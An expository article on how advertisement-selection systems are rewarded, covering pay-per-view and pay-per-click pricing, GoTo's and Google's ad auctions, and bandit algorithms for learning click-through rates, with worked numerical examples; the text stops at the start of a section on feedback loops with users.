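# Rewarding advertisement-selection systems with impressions and clicks, and the feedback loops with users

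## Paying for views, then for clicks (1994 to 2009)

Online advertising pays for much of what people use for free on the web, especially search engines. An *ad-selection system* is the software that decides which advertisement, if any, to show each time someone opens a page. The system behind a large search engine handles hundreds of millions of queries a day, according to Microsoft slides on ad placement, so human editors could not choose the ads themselves.

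Most of these systems learn from what people did with earlier ads, chiefly from whether they clicked. Engineers build them to maximize a number called the *reward*, which in advertising is usually revenue or something close to it, such as the count of clicks. Clicks are an often decent *proxy*, or measurable stand-in, for a person's interest in what the ad offers. But the system's choices also change what it later learns from, which creates a *feedback loop*. An ad that nobody sees gets no clicks, people who see several bad ads in a row may stop looking, and advertisers make more ads like the ones that succeed. Whether this loop leaves people better served, more annoyed or manipulated depends a good deal on the reward, which has mostly followed what advertisers would agree to pay for.

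### From request to payment

Three parties meet on a page with ads. The *user* is the person looking at it. The *publisher* runs it, and may be a newspaper site or a search engine. The *advertiser* writes the ad and offers money to have people see it or click on it. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, describe the system behind Microsoft's search engine Bing, and they are frank about whose side it is on: the publisher operates it, so its designers make it further the publisher's interests. (Smaller publishers often leave the job to an advertising network, which runs the system for them.)

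When a user types "coffee grinder" into a search engine, the browser sends the query to the publisher's server. Advertisers have already stored their ads there, each with a list of keywords, a rule for how closely a query must match them, and a *bid*, the most the advertiser will pay for a click from a matching query. While the page loads, the ad-selection system finds the ads that match the query, ranks them, decides how many to show and where, and calculates what each advertiser will owe if the user clicks its ad. Each display of an ad to a user counts as one *impression*.

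If the user clicks, the publisher records the click and the browser opens the advertiser's site. There the user may buy a grinder, or look around and leave. A purchase, sign-up or other action the advertiser wanted from the visit is called a *conversion*. *Sponsored search* (Jansen and Mullen, 2008) explains that, at the end of the billing period, the search engine charges the advertiser for the clicks and supplies statistics on the campaign, which the advertiser uses to change its bids, budget and keywords. Even in this simple account, the advertiser adjusts to the system while the system adjusts to the user.

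The *click-through rate*, or CTR, is clicks divided by impressions, so 12 clicks on 1,000 impressions make a CTR of 1.2%. *Ad load* is the share of what a person sees that is advertising. If three of the ten links on a results page are ads, the ad load is 30%.

A publisher can charge advertisers per view, per click or per conversion, and the choice determines who loses money when an ad does not work. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, point out that no unit of internet advertising is natural for everyone involved. An advertiser cares about the cost of winning a paying customer, while a search company cares about its revenue per search.

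Under payment per view, the advertiser carries the whole risk that an ad will draw few clicks. At $10 per thousand impressions, a click costs the advertiser $1 if the CTR is 1% and $10 if it is 0.1%, but the publisher earns $10 either way. The publisher therefore has little immediate reason to care whether the ad is good, and it can double its income from the page by fitting in a second ad.

Payment per click splits the risk between the publisher and the advertiser. The publisher earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks, and the advertiser pays for each click even if the visitor buys nothing. The publisher therefore has a reason to prefer ads that attract clicks, whatever happens afterwards.

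When advertisers pay per conversion, the publisher bears nearly all the risk, including the risk that the advertiser's shop is slow, expensive or out of stock. The publisher also has to trust someone else's count of sales, because they take place on the advertiser's site. Edelman and colleagues cite the example of Amazon's Associates program, which pays websites a percentage of what the customers they send spend. However, payment per click became standard in search advertising, and Edelman and colleagues describe it as a middle ground between payment per impression and payment per conversion.

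### Banners by the thousand

In October 1994 HotWired, an early web magazine, placed 468-by-60-pixel banners at the top of its pages for AT&T, Club Med, the drinks brand Zima and others. Poynter's *A Banner Decade* treats this as the start of online advertising. No system selected the ads. A programmer wrote AT&T's banner into the page's code, so everyone who opened the page got it.

Early online advertising took its terms of sale from print. Edelman and colleagues describe flat fees for a fixed number of showings, typically a thousand, hence the abbreviation CPM, for cost per thousand. Advertisers and publishers negotiated each contract separately, and the minimum was usually a few thousand dollars a month, which kept small businesses out.

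The founder of the agency behind AT&T's banner told Digiday that its initial CTR was 44%. CBS News (2009) reports a figure of 78% from Frank D'Angelo, an advertising executive who worked on the first HotWired campaign. Both numbers are recollections and may not refer to the same banner, but both indicate that a very large share of the people who saw these banners clicked on them, at a time when a clickable picture was a novelty. Clicks were already a somewhat unreliable proxy for interest in the product, since many must have come from curiosity about banners and not about long-distance telephone service.

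The counting was also primitive. Staff at the agency got log files from publishers and searched them for requests for the ad's image file, which they marked, according to Digiday, with a highlighter pen. Such a log shows only that a server sent the image to a browser, so advertisers who paid per view were always paying for images sent, whether or not anyone looked at them.

Paying publishers by the impression predictably led to more ads. In the *Form S-1* that registered its 2004 share offering, Google complained that many internet companies, "in their quest for revenue", had cluttered their sites with intrusive or untargeted advertising, including pop-ups and ads that took over whole pages. Google was selling an alternative, so it was not a neutral witness, but the behavior it described is what one would expect of publishers who earn by the impression and bear none of the cost when an impression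 has no effect.

### GoTo sells the click

GoTo.com, a search company in Pasadena that later took the name Overture and became part of Yahoo, made the first large break with payment per view. Edelman and colleagues date its new model to 1997, but reports from the time suggest 1998. GoTo announced the service in February 1998, according to Internet News' *And Now, a Pay-to-Play Search Directory* (1998). Cox (1999), in *GoTo.com Hopes to Raise $64 Million in IPO*, reports that the company was founded in September 1997 and that it launched in June 1998. The 1997 date probably refers to the company and the 1998 date to the service.

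GoTo ranked advertisers in the results for a search term by their bids, highest first, and charged each its own bid whenever somebody clicked. By late June 1998 the company claimed more than 1,000 advertisers, who were paying between one cent and a dollar per click, according to Internet News' *GoTo.com Claims More than 1,000 Advertisers* (1998). Two years later it had more than 25,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Pay-Per-Click Concept Gets GoTo.com Farther* (2000) gives an average bid of 17 cents and describes a typical advertiser as paying $600 a month for about 3,500 visitors. Revenue rose from $822,000 in 1998 to $26.8 million in 1999, though the company's losses still exceeded its revenue.

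GoTo argued that its payment rule was enough to protect users. In *GoTo.com Announces Initial Public Offering* (1999), the company reasoned that advertisers bid only on keywords relevant to what they sell because they have to pay for every click. This is partly right, since a florist who bids on "car insurance" and gets clicks will pay for visitors who do not want flowers. But the argument fails for ads that hardly anybody clicks. Under GoTo's rule, an advertiser could bid $5, take the top place and draw one click per thousand impressions. It would then pay $5 in total for a thousand impressions in the best position on the page. The advertiser would have no reason to complain, but the publisher would have wasted its best space, and about 999 people would have had to look past the ad.

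Charging advertisers their own bids caused a separate problem. GoTo let advertisers see their rivals' bids, as it advertised in *GoTo.Com Announces First Round Of Financing Totaling More Than $6 Million*, and change their own at any time. Edelman and colleagues give an example with two places on the page, the upper one getting 200 clicks an hour and the lower one 100, and three advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The second advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a place. The first then needs to bid only $2.02 for the top, the second answers with $2.03, and they keep outbidding each other. If we continue the arithmetic, the climb stops at about $3, where the second advertiser does better to drop back to $2.01 and take the lower place. The first then has no reason to pay $3 for the top, so it cuts its bid to $2.02 and the cycle repeats. Bids never settle, advertisers spend money on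 robots to do the bidding, and it is hard to tell from the prices what a click is worth to anyone.

### Google multiplies the bid by the click-through rate

Google also began by charging for views. In 2000 it sold text ads beside its search results through a sales force, and on 23 October it opened a self-service version, AdWords (History of Information reproduces the launch announcement). Dr. Dobb's reported that AdWords customers paid $8 to $15 per thousand impressions and that the CTR of these ads was four to five times that of ordinary banners.

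On 20 February 2002, Google (2002) announced AdWords Select, under which advertisers paid only for clicks. It ranked ads by performance, meaning CTR, and price per click together. Google pointed out that other pay-per-click services automatically gave the top place to whoever offered the most per click. Google's premium ads were still paid for by the view until 1 January 2004, so for nearly two years the company charged for both views and clicks on the same results pages. OpenAI made the same switch from views to clicks with its chatbot ads in 2026.

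Sources differ on how the first version combined the two quantities. Internet News' 2002 report *Google Edges Closer to Overture Formula* describes a two-step procedure in which the highest bidders got access to the top three places and their clicks then determined their order. Edelman and colleagues say that Google multiplied each bid by a "quality score", which at first was the estimated CTR. Google's announcement fits either account. By the time Google (2008) explained the system to the public, it was clearly multiplying the two.

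That 2008 post gives the example of an advertiser who sells jets and will pay a great deal per click, but gets few clicks because few people can afford a jet. A second advertiser will pay far less per click but gets many more clicks. Google says the top position should go to the ad with the higher total value, which is the bid per click times the number of clicks the ad is likely to get. Hal Varian, an economist at Google and at Berkeley, explained the reasoning in a passage quoted in eWeek's *Google's Varian on Search Ad Auction Quality Scores*. The search engine has impressions to sell, but advertisers want to buy clicks, so multiplying the bid by a forecast of clicks converts an offer for clicks into a value for impressions.

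Google's advertising revenue rose from $67 million in 2001 to $319 million in 2002 and $917 million in 2003. In its registration document, Google attributed part of the 2002 increase to payment per click, which had brought in many new advertisers. It attributed most of the growth to more paid clicks and displayed ads rather than higher fees. Google was also expanding onto other companies' sites in these years, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the ranking rule. Overture soon copied Google's pricing, and Yahoo, which bought Overture in 2003, added quality to its ranking in 2007.

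### The rank-score auction

Bottou and colleagues set out the mature form of this auction step by step. Write *b* for an advertiser's bid per click. For each ad that fits the query, and for each place on the page where the ad could go, a statistical model estimates *q*, the probability that the user will click on that ad in that place. The *rank score* is the product:

rank score = *b* × *q*

This is the money the publisher can expect from the impression if the advertiser pays its full bid. The system then compares the possible page layouts, including one with no ads, and picks the combination of places and ads with the largest total rank score. Its choice must follow policy rules, such as a ban on showing two ads from the same advertiser at once, and each ad must meet a *reserve*, the minimum score required to occupy a given place.

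The publisher sets its own reserve, a minimum that keeps ad load down. Rank scores are never negative, so adding another ad to the page can only raise the total. Without the reserve, maximizing that total would fill every available space with whatever ads were on offer.

The price comes from a separate calculation. An advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have left the outcome of the auction unchanged. To keep its place, an ad's score must stay at or above the score of the next ad in line, and above the reserve. Dividing by the ad's own click probability turns that threshold into a price:

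price per click = (score to beat) ÷ *q*

The score to beat is the next ad's score or the reserve, whichever is higher. Economists call this a generalized second-price auction. If all ads are equally likely to be clicked, each advertiser pays the bid of the one below. Edelman and colleagues apply this to their three advertisers, who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. If all three bid their values, the first pays $4 per click and the second $2, so they pay $800 and $200 an hour. Neither gains by changing its bid, so the bids stop climbing and collapsing.

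The same economists prove that bidding truthfully is not always the best strategy under this rule. Suppose the lower place drew 199 clicks an hour instead of 100. The first advertiser would then earn $1,200 an hour by bidding truthfully (200 clicks at a profit of $6) and $1,592 by dropping to second place (199 clicks at a profit of $8). So a bid is only rough evidence of what a click is worth to the advertiser. This is a limitation for ad selection, because the bid is the only part of the formula that can reflect what happens after the click.

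Microsoft's slides describe some complications in practice. Many queries attract only one advertiser, so the reserve price alone sets the price. An advertiser also places a single bid that applies to many separate auctions, and the most active advertisers revise it every 15 minutes.

*Online Ad Auctions* (Varian, 2009) states essentially the same rules for the major search engines of the time, with the simplifying assumption that expected CTR is the product of a factor for the ad and a factor for the position. A better position therefore raises every ad's expected CTR by the same proportion, which lets the system compare ads that have appeared in different positions. The assumption does not help with an ad that has never appeared. The system has to show that ad and observe whether users click, which is the problem that bandit algorithms address.

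### Three ads compared

A small example shows how much it matters what the system counts. Three ads compete for a single space on a page, and each would get 1,000 impressions if chosen. For simplicity, the winning advertiser pays its full bid.

| Per 1,000 impressions | Ad A | Ad B | Ad C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $0.20 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| CTR | 6% | 1.2% | 1% |
| Clicks | 60 | 12 | 10 |
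| Revenue to the publisher | $12 | $24 | $10 |
| Share of clicks that convert | 0.2% | 2% | 5% |
| Purchases | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

A system rewarded for clicks will show A, one rewarded for revenue will show B, and one rewarded for purchases will show C. C gets the fewest clicks of the three but leads to twice as many purchases as B. A system rewarded only for impressions has no basis for choosing among them, since each gets 1,000.

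GoTo's ranking by bid would produce the order B, C, A, while ranking by rank score gives B, A, C. B still wins, but A overtakes C because of its higher CTR, even though someone who clicks on C is 25 times as likely to buy as someone who clicks on A. Multiplying by CTR corrects GoTo's tendency to favor expensive ads that nobody clicks, but it also gives an advantage to cheap ads that many people click without lasting interest.

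C may not be the ad that deserves to win, because counting purchases treats them all as equal. At these bids, the advertisers behind A and B each pay $100 per purchase, and C's advertiser pays $20. If they bid roughly what a click is worth to them, a sale earns A's and B's advertisers about $100 and C's about $20. Revenue gives some weight to how much a sale matters, although only to the seller. None of the rows records whether the 60 people who clicked on A were glad they did. The figures would be the same whether they enjoyed a film trailer or followed a misleading headline and left at once.

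B scores $0.024 per impression, and A, the next best, scores $0.012. Under the real pricing rule, B pays A's score divided by B's click rate, which is $0.012 ÷ 0.012, or $1.00 per click. That is half of B's bid, and the publisher collects $12 from 12 clicks. A reserve of $0.018 per impression would raise the price to $1.50 per click and the publisher's revenue to $18. A reserve above $0.024 would leave the space empty.

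Dividing by *q* also gives advertisers a lasting reason to make their ads more clickable, with only a weak check on how they do it. Suppose B's advertiser finds a catchier wording that doubles its CTR to 2.4%. Its price per click falls to $0.50, so it now gets 24 clicks for the same total of $12. Everybody gains if the new visitors buy as readily as the old ones, but the advertiser loses nothing even if they don't.

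### Adding the user to the score

Publishers soon found the plain rank score inadequate. The Microsoft slides list the publisher as the seller in auction theory and the advertisers as the buyers, but put a question mark in place of the user's role. A publisher can use the theory to get the most out of a given auction, but also needs people to come back for the next one.

Bottou and colleagues list what goes wrong when the ranking ignores users' continued satisfaction. Too many irrelevant ads can train people to stop noticing ads altogether, or drive them to a competing site. Advertisers can lift an irrelevant ad for a while by raising its bid. Some also write deceptive ads that collect many clicks and lead to spam sites. A high click probability is then a symptom of the problem, but it still raises the ad's rank score. Bottou and colleagues observe that users' continued satisfaction matters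 more to the publisher than to the advertisers. An advertiser who annoys people on a search page shares the damage with every other advertiser there, while the publisher has no one to share it with.

So publishers added terms to the score for the ad's relevance and the user's satisfaction. In the example above, deducting $3 per 1,000 impressions for a disappointing landing page (the page the ad leads to) would cut A's score from $12 to $9 and put C ahead. Google's quality score, for example, began as the estimated CTR. By 2008, according to Jansen and Mullen, it also included the relevance of the keyword and the quality of the landing page and the site, and both human reviewers and software checked for deceptive practices. Google changed its ranking again in 2011.

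Google's motive was mostly long-run revenue, and it did not hide this. In its 2004 registration document, it warned investors that removing ads with low click-through rates could reduce its advertising revenue in the near term. It justified the practice by its experience that a better service brings more traffic and word-of-mouth promotion. Companies describe themselves favorably in such documents, but they also have legal reasons to disclose costs like this one.

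Google told investors that its technology rewarded the ads users preferred and removed those they did not find helpful, and it judged preference largely by CTR. The same measurement was therefore used both to forecast revenue and to gauge what users wanted. By that measure, A is the most helpful ad of the three. Jansen and Mullen cite a 2005 Pew survey in which 38% of searchers said they were unaware of any distinction between sponsored and ordinary results, so some of those who clicked on an ad presumably took it for a search result.

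Landing-page checks tried to judge ads by more than their clicks. These checks need their own data, and Bottou and colleagues report that at Bing, additional statistical models supplied the adjustments alongside the model that predicted clicks. The system also discounted bids, adapting the discounts to circumstances where the simple theory did not hold. By then the ad-selection system had become a set of interacting learned models, whose outputs affected the users and advertisers who would generate the next round of training data.

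## Learning by trial which advertisement is clicked (1999 to 2014)

The rank-score auction multiplies each bid by the probability of a click, so the system needs that probability for every ad, including new ones. *Predicting Clicks* (Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno, 2007) points out that a publisher can measure the click-through rate of an ad it has shown many times, but needs another method for a new ad. The paper estimates the rate from features of the ad and its keywords, so the estimate for a new coffee grinder ad can use data from similar ads. This initial estimate also helps determine whether the ad gets the impressions that would correct it.

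### Banners with quotas

Engineers faced an easier version of the problem in the late 1990s, when publishers sold banner ads in fixed quantities. The system had to show each banner the agreed number of times, and could choose only which pages or searches to show it with. In November 1999, Langheinrich and Nakamura, researchers at the Japanese electronics company NEC, applied for a patent on a system that matched ads to the page or search topic to maximize the probability of a click. Their system collected no data that could identify the user.

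Showing the ad with the highest CTR each time is a poor way to fill quotas. *Improvements in Practical Aspects of Optimally Scheduling Web Advertising* (Nakamura, 2002) gives an example with three ads, each with a quota of 10,000 impressions. Ad 1 gets a CTR of 2.2% everywhere. Ad 2 gets 2.1% everywhere except on sports pages in the afternoon, where it gets 1.1%. Ad 3 gets 1% in the afternoon and 2% at other times. A system that always picks the best remaining ad uses up ad 1 on the first 10,000 page views, then ad 2, then ad 3, and gets about 530 clicks from 30,000 impressions, no more than a random choice would. If it saves ad 1 for afternoon sports pages, where the other two do badly, it gets 630.

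Nakamura finds the best schedule with linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing a total under fixed limits. *Targeted Advertising with Inventory Management*, a paper from Microsoft, does much the same using known attributes of each visitor. Both calculations take the click-through rates as given. *Learning to Optimally Schedule Internet Banner Advertisements* (Abe and Nakamura, 1999) had studied methods for estimating these rates while the campaign runs. Nakamura says these methods matter most in the initial phase, when few clicks have been recorded.

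### The contextual bandit

Statisticians had long studied a similar problem, called the *multi-armed bandit* after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown odds and can learn a machine's odds only by playing it. Pandey and Olston applied this to search ads in 2006, in *Handling Advertisements of Unknown Quality in Search Advertising*. In their model, each search phrase has its own row of machines, which are the ads that target the phrase. An ad's CTR is the chance that its machine pays out, and its bid is the size of the payout.

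The odds on a search page also depend on who is looking. A *contextual bandit* is a bandit problem in which the learner sees something about the situation before it chooses. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, define it as a series of rounds. For advertising, each round goes as follows:

1. The system observes the *context*, which can include the query or page and what the person has chosen before.
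2. It takes an *action*, which is to show one of the available ads.
3. It receives a reward of 1 if the person clicks and 0 otherwise, and updates its estimates. It learns nothing about what the person would have done with any other ad.

With this reward, an ad's expected reward is its CTR. Li and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the expected reward of always choosing the best option for each context minus the expected reward of what the learner actually chose:

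regret after *T* rounds = E[total reward of the best choices] − E[total reward of the learner's choices]

The mathematics allows rewards other than clicks. In *Beyond the Click-Through Rate*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2018) maximize the revenue from what people do after clicking, while keeping the total click-through rate above a threshold. But clicks are plentiful and arrive within seconds, and they became the usual reward.

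### How the better ad disappears

Suppose that ad A has a true CTR of 4% and ad B one of 5%, and that both rates are unknown. The system shows each ad 100 times, and A gets 6 clicks while B gets 3. With these rates, the weaker ad will have more clicks after 100 impressions each about 30% of the time.

A *greedy* system always shows the ad with the highest measured click rate so far, so it now shows A. As the impressions accumulate, A's measured rate drifts down from 6% toward 4%, while B's stays at 3% because B gets no impressions. A has roughly a 15% chance of eventually having a streak bad enough to pull its measured rate below 3%, in which case the system would show B again. In the remaining 85% of cases, the system never shows B again and loses one click per hundred impressions, a fifth of what B would have brought in, for as long as the two ads run.

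More data does not help, because even after a million impressions the system's estimate of A's CTR would be almost exact and its estimate of B's would still be wrong. The system can correct an overestimate because it keeps showing the ad and recording whether users click, but an underestimate persists because the system stops showing the ad and collects no more data on it.

Bing's engineers knew about this problem. Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues (2010), in *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising*, describe the click predictor that took over at Bing in the summer of 2009, after doing well in two internal competitions. They observe that the predictor's output effectively determines which ads will be in its future training data, and that greedy selection ignores the long-term benefit of exploring the full stock of ads. *Exploration* means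 showing an ad that does not currently look best in order to learn about it, while *exploitation* means using what the system already knows.

### Showing a random ad now and then

The simplest remedy is to pick an ad at random in a small share of cases and the current best ad in the rest. The method is called *ε-greedy*, after the Greek letter ε (epsilon) used for the share of random picks.

With ε at 10% and two ads, B gets 5 of every 100 impressions while A leads. If both ads perform at their true rates from here on, B's measured rate passes A's after about 120 further impressions of B, or about 2,400 impressions in all. The system then switches, and B gets 95 of every 100. Because the other 5 still go to A, the system loses one click per 2,000 impressions, compared with one per 100 for the greedy system.

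Exploring this way loses few clicks, but only because A is nearly as good as B. A random choice ignores everything the system has learned, so an ad that has gone unclicked 10,000 times gets as many exploratory impressions as a new one. With hundreds of ads, most of the exploratory impressions go to ads that the data already give good reason to reject. These losses also continue indefinitely unless the engineers reduce ε over time.

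### A bonus for uncertainty

Exploration is more useful for ads with thin records. An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule therefore adds a bonus to each ad's measured rate that shrinks as its impressions accumulate, and shows the ad with the highest sum. In the version that Li and colleagues tested:

score = measured CTR + α ÷ √*n*

Here *n* is the number of times the system has shown the ad, and the engineers choose α. The formula uses a square root because the error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

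If α = 0.5 and each ad has 100 impressions, both get a bonus of 5 percentage points. A scores 11% and B scores 8%, so the system shows A. As A gets more impressions, its bonus shrinks and its inflated CTR falls. After another 150 impressions, A has about 12 clicks from 250, a measured rate of 4.8%, and a bonus of 3.2 points. Its score is now just below B's 8%, so the system shows B again without making any random choices.

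The right size for the bonus is hard to choose. Pandey and Olston use √(2 ln *N* ÷ *n*), where *N* is the number of searches for the phrase so far that day. They prove that with this bonus the number of wrong choices grows only with the logarithm of the number of searches. But with 200 searches and 100 impressions per ad, the bonus is 33 percentage points, more than five times A's measured CTR, so the system would keep splitting its impressions nearly evenly for a long time. Pandey and Olston also propose a smaller bonus, which has no such proof but which they expect to work better in practice. Li and colleagues likewise tune α on data because the theoretical value can be too large.

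Pandey and Olston add the bonus to the measured click rate and multiply the sum by the bid, so the bonus counts twice as much for an untested ad at $2 a click as for one at $1. About 60% of the advertisers in their Yahoo sample also set a daily budget, and an ad can use up its budget soon after the system has learned that it is good. For ads with budgets, they prove a weaker guarantee: the system earns at least half of what a perfectly informed one would, minus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of searches.

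### LinUCB and the Yahoo front page

A plain UCB rule keeps one record per ad and treats everyone alike. LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues introduced, makes both the estimate and the bonus depend on the context. It describes the context by a list of numbers *x*, and assumes that the CTR is a weighted sum of them:

score = *x*ᵀ*w* + α √(*x*ᵀ*M*⁻¹*x*)

The weights *w* come from fitting the ad's past clicks. The matrix *M* records which contexts the ad has appeared in, and the term under the root is large when the current context is unlike those.

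If *x* is the number 1 for every person, then *M* equals *n* + 1 and the bonus is α ÷ √(*n* + 1), which is almost exactly the plain rule. Now suppose *x* distinguishes people who have bought coffee equipment before from people who have not, and all of B's 100 impressions went to people who have not. B's bonus is still about 5 percentage points for another non-buyer, but it is 50 percentage points for a previous buyer, because the system has no data on how previous buyers respond to B. LinUCB will therefore try B on previous buyers, even though B's overall record is poor.

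Li and colleagues tested it on news articles rather than ads. Yahoo's front page highlighted one story from a small pool that editors had chosen. For a random sample of visits in May 2009, Yahoo picked the story at random and recorded whether the person clicked. The researchers tuned each algorithm on one day of these records and then replayed about 36 million events from a later week. The table gives some of the resulting click-through rates as multiples of the rate from random choice. It also includes results for algorithms that could learn from only 1% of the data, which imitates a much larger pool of stories.

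| Algorithm | All data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, same for everyone | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| UCB, same for everyone | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| ε-greedy with user features | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB, separate weights per article | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, some weights shared between articles | 1.730 | 1.482 |

LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than plain ε-greedy. Most of that gain came from using features of the user, since ε-greedy with the same features was 10.8% ahead, and with plentiful data plain UCB did no better than plain ε-greedy. The exploration method mattered much more when data was scarce. With 1% of the data, plain UCB was 9.7% ahead of plain ε-greedy, and the version of LinUCB that applied what it learned about one article to others was 20% ahead. Advertising is probably closer to the scarce-data case, since a large system has far more ads than Yahoo's editors had stories.

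These figures are for traffic on which the system used what it had learned without exploring. On the traffic where it was exploring, plain ε-greedy scored 1.326 with all the data and plain UCB scored 1.569, so the users on whom ε-greedy experimented saw noticeably less appealing stories.

### Thompson sampling

An older idea, which William Thompson published in 1933, is to show each ad with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one. The system keeps a distribution of plausible values for each ad's CTR, draws one value at random from each, and shows the ad with the highest draw.

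The usual distribution for a click rate is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters. If the system starts by treating all rates between 0 and 100% as equally likely, the parameters are the number of clicks plus one and the number of impressions without a click plus one. Advertisement A, with 6 clicks and 94 impressions without a click, gets Beta(7, 95), which has a mean of 6.9%. Advertisement B gets Beta(4, 98), with a mean of 3.9%.

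The two distributions overlap a lot. A draw for B is higher than a draw for A about 17% of the time, so B gets roughly one impression in six. Suppose B therefore gets 100 of the next 600 impressions and both ads are clicked at their true rates. The distributions become Beta(27, 575) for A and Beta(9, 193) for B. Both means are about 4.5%, and B's draw is higher a little under half the time. As evidence for B builds up, A's share of impressions falls toward zero without anyone setting a schedule for it.

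Chapelle and Li, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, tried the method on display ads from Yahoo in 2011. They used real ads and real contexts, with about 13,000 contexts an hour for four days and an average of 1,364 ads to choose from in each context. They simulated the clicks, setting the probability of a click on each ad with a formula close to one they had fitted to real clicks. Because they knew these probabilities, they could calculate the regret exactly.

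| Method, at its best setting | Regret |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 3.72% |
| LinUCB | 4.14% |
| ε-greedy | 4.98% |
| Greedy | 5.00% |
| Random | 31.95% |

Thompson sampling performed best, but the greedy system did surprisingly well, and adding random choices barely improved it. A random ad was so much worse than a good one that each random choice greatly reduced the chance of a click. Chapelle and Li suggest that the changing contexts made the greedy system explore somewhat anyway, because an ad that loses in one context may win in another, and the model then learns about it. So the lock-in example, with two ads and no context, probably exaggerates the danger for a large system.

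The setup made the task easier for all the learners, because the artificial clicks came from the same type of formula they were fitting. The artificial users also could not get tired of ads or learn to distrust them.

Thompson sampling has a practical advantage when feedback is delayed. Large systems usually update in batches, and between updates a UCB rule shows everyone in the same context the same ad, even if it is a poor choice, while Thompson sampling varies its choices. In a simulation with ten items and a million rounds, Chapelle and Li found a regret of 24,145 clicks for UCB and 9,105 for Thompson sampling when feedback was immediate. When feedback arrived every 1,000 rounds, regret rose to 226,220 for UCB and 59,256 for Thompson sampling.

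### What the person chose before

The Yahoo test shows how users' past choices enter these systems. Each user was described by over 1,000 yes-or-no attributes. Some recorded gender, age band and location, but about 1,000 were categories summarizing what the person had previously read or used on Yahoo's sites. Storing and retrieving all of this for every visit would have been impractical, so the researchers compressed it. They used older data to estimate how much each user liked each category of article, sorted users with similar tastes into five groups, and described each person by how closely they matched each group. LinUCB received only those five numbers and a constant as its description of the user.

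Bing's predictor used much more information than the NEC system of 1999, which looked only at the page or the search topic. Graepel and colleagues list the person's search history and user data among its inputs, along with the query, the time, the location and the text of the ad. They mention that a user ID can take a billion values. Some visitors still have no available history because they are new, browse in incognito mode or block cookies, and Chen and colleagues design their algorithm for that case.

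Past choices improve predictions, but they also undermine the contextual bandit's assumption that each context is unaffected by what the system did before. Li and colleagues make this assumption when they evaluate their algorithms, and say it may be reasonable for different users. It is less reasonable for the same user on two visits. If the system shows someone a loan ad on Monday and they click, their context on Tuesday includes an interest in loans. The record contains only choices the system offered, so a person's apparent tastes partly reflect which ads it tried first. A bandit learner does not account for this effect when it chooses an ad, whereas reinforcement learning that optimizes long-term reward does.

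Users' tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Wang (2021), in *The Use of Bandit Algorithms in Intelligent Interactive Recommender Systems*, criticizes the usual algorithms for assuming that the same context always has the same expected reward, and proposes letting the weights drift over time. A system that allows for drift has to keep exploring, because even well-tested estimates go out of date.

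### An ad nobody looked at

A person may not click an ad because they did not see it, but a reward of 0 is supposed to mean that they did not want it. Richardson and colleagues note that the order in which a search engine displays ads strongly affects whether a user sees an ad and whether they click on it, an effect called *position bias*. Varian's split of CTR into an ad factor and a position factor can correct for this bias if the position factor is the probability that a person looks there.

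The difference between A's 6 clicks and B's 3 could come entirely from where the advertisements were shown. If A's 100 impressions were all at the top of the page, where (say) everyone looks, and B's 100 were all in a place where half of the people look, then only about 50 people saw B. Three clicks from 50 people is 6%, the same as A. The bonus for uncertainty would not help here, because it counts all 100 of B's impressions as evidence, including the 50 or so that nobody saw.

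The error also grows over time, because an ad with a low estimate gets a worse position, fewer people see it there, and its measured CTR falls further. Bing's predictor included the display location among its inputs, which lets a model estimate how each ad would do in the same position. But the model can only separate the ad's effect from the position's if the same ads have appeared in several positions, so the system has to explore positions as well as ads. If B has only appeared at the bottom, its three clicks could be due to a dull ad or a bad position.

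### Exploration inside the auction

Later systems continued to explore but used different models. *Exploration for search advertising* (Alle, Chandra and colleagues, 2020), a patent that belonged to Yahoo, describes selectively raising the predicted click probability of "cold" ads, which lack a reliable CTR estimate. *Adversarial Gradient Driven Exploration for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2021) applies exploration to neural networks. These can learn complicated patterns in a person's history, but unlike LinUCB they have no simple formula for how uncertain a prediction is. One general solution is to train several networks and use how much their predictions differ as the measure of uncertainty.

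In an auction, boosting new ads also changes what other advertisers pay. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) studies this with data from an advertising platform in Asia, and finds that maximizing revenue takes substantially more exploration than learning alone would justify. The additional revenue comes from new ads that lose narrowly. If A and B both bid $1 per click, and the system estimates A's CTR at 4% and B's at 3%, A wins and pays B's score (its bid times its CTR) divided by A's CTR, which is 0.03 ÷ 0.04, or 75 cents per click. If the platform raises its estimate for B to 3.9%, A still wins but pays 97.5 cents.

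The finding comes from a model of one platform's auctions and mostly covers policies no more aggressive than those in its data. It also leaves out pacing, the common practice of spreading an advertiser's budget over the day. Still, it gives platforms a reason to boost new ads that has little to do with learning which ones people prefer. In this example, the platform earns 30% more from every click on A, while B, the better ad, still gets no impressions.

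## Training on clicks that the system itself caused (2012 to 2026)

Bottou and colleagues describe three feedback loops at Bing. The choice of ads changes how willing people are to visit the site and click, what advertisers bid, and what data the next click model learns from. For example, an advertiser will probably reconsider its bid if its price per click rises from 75 to 97.5 cents because the platform has boosted its estimate for a rival. Bandit algorithms leave out such reactions because they wrongly assume that earlier pages do not affect later ones.

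### Users, advertisers and training data

In the user loop, the ads that the system shows affect people's later visits. They can drive people away, teach them to ignore ads, or change what they look for next. If someone searches for a coffee grinder, sees an ad for an espresso machine and then searches for espresso machines, the system is now choosing ads for a query that it partly caused.

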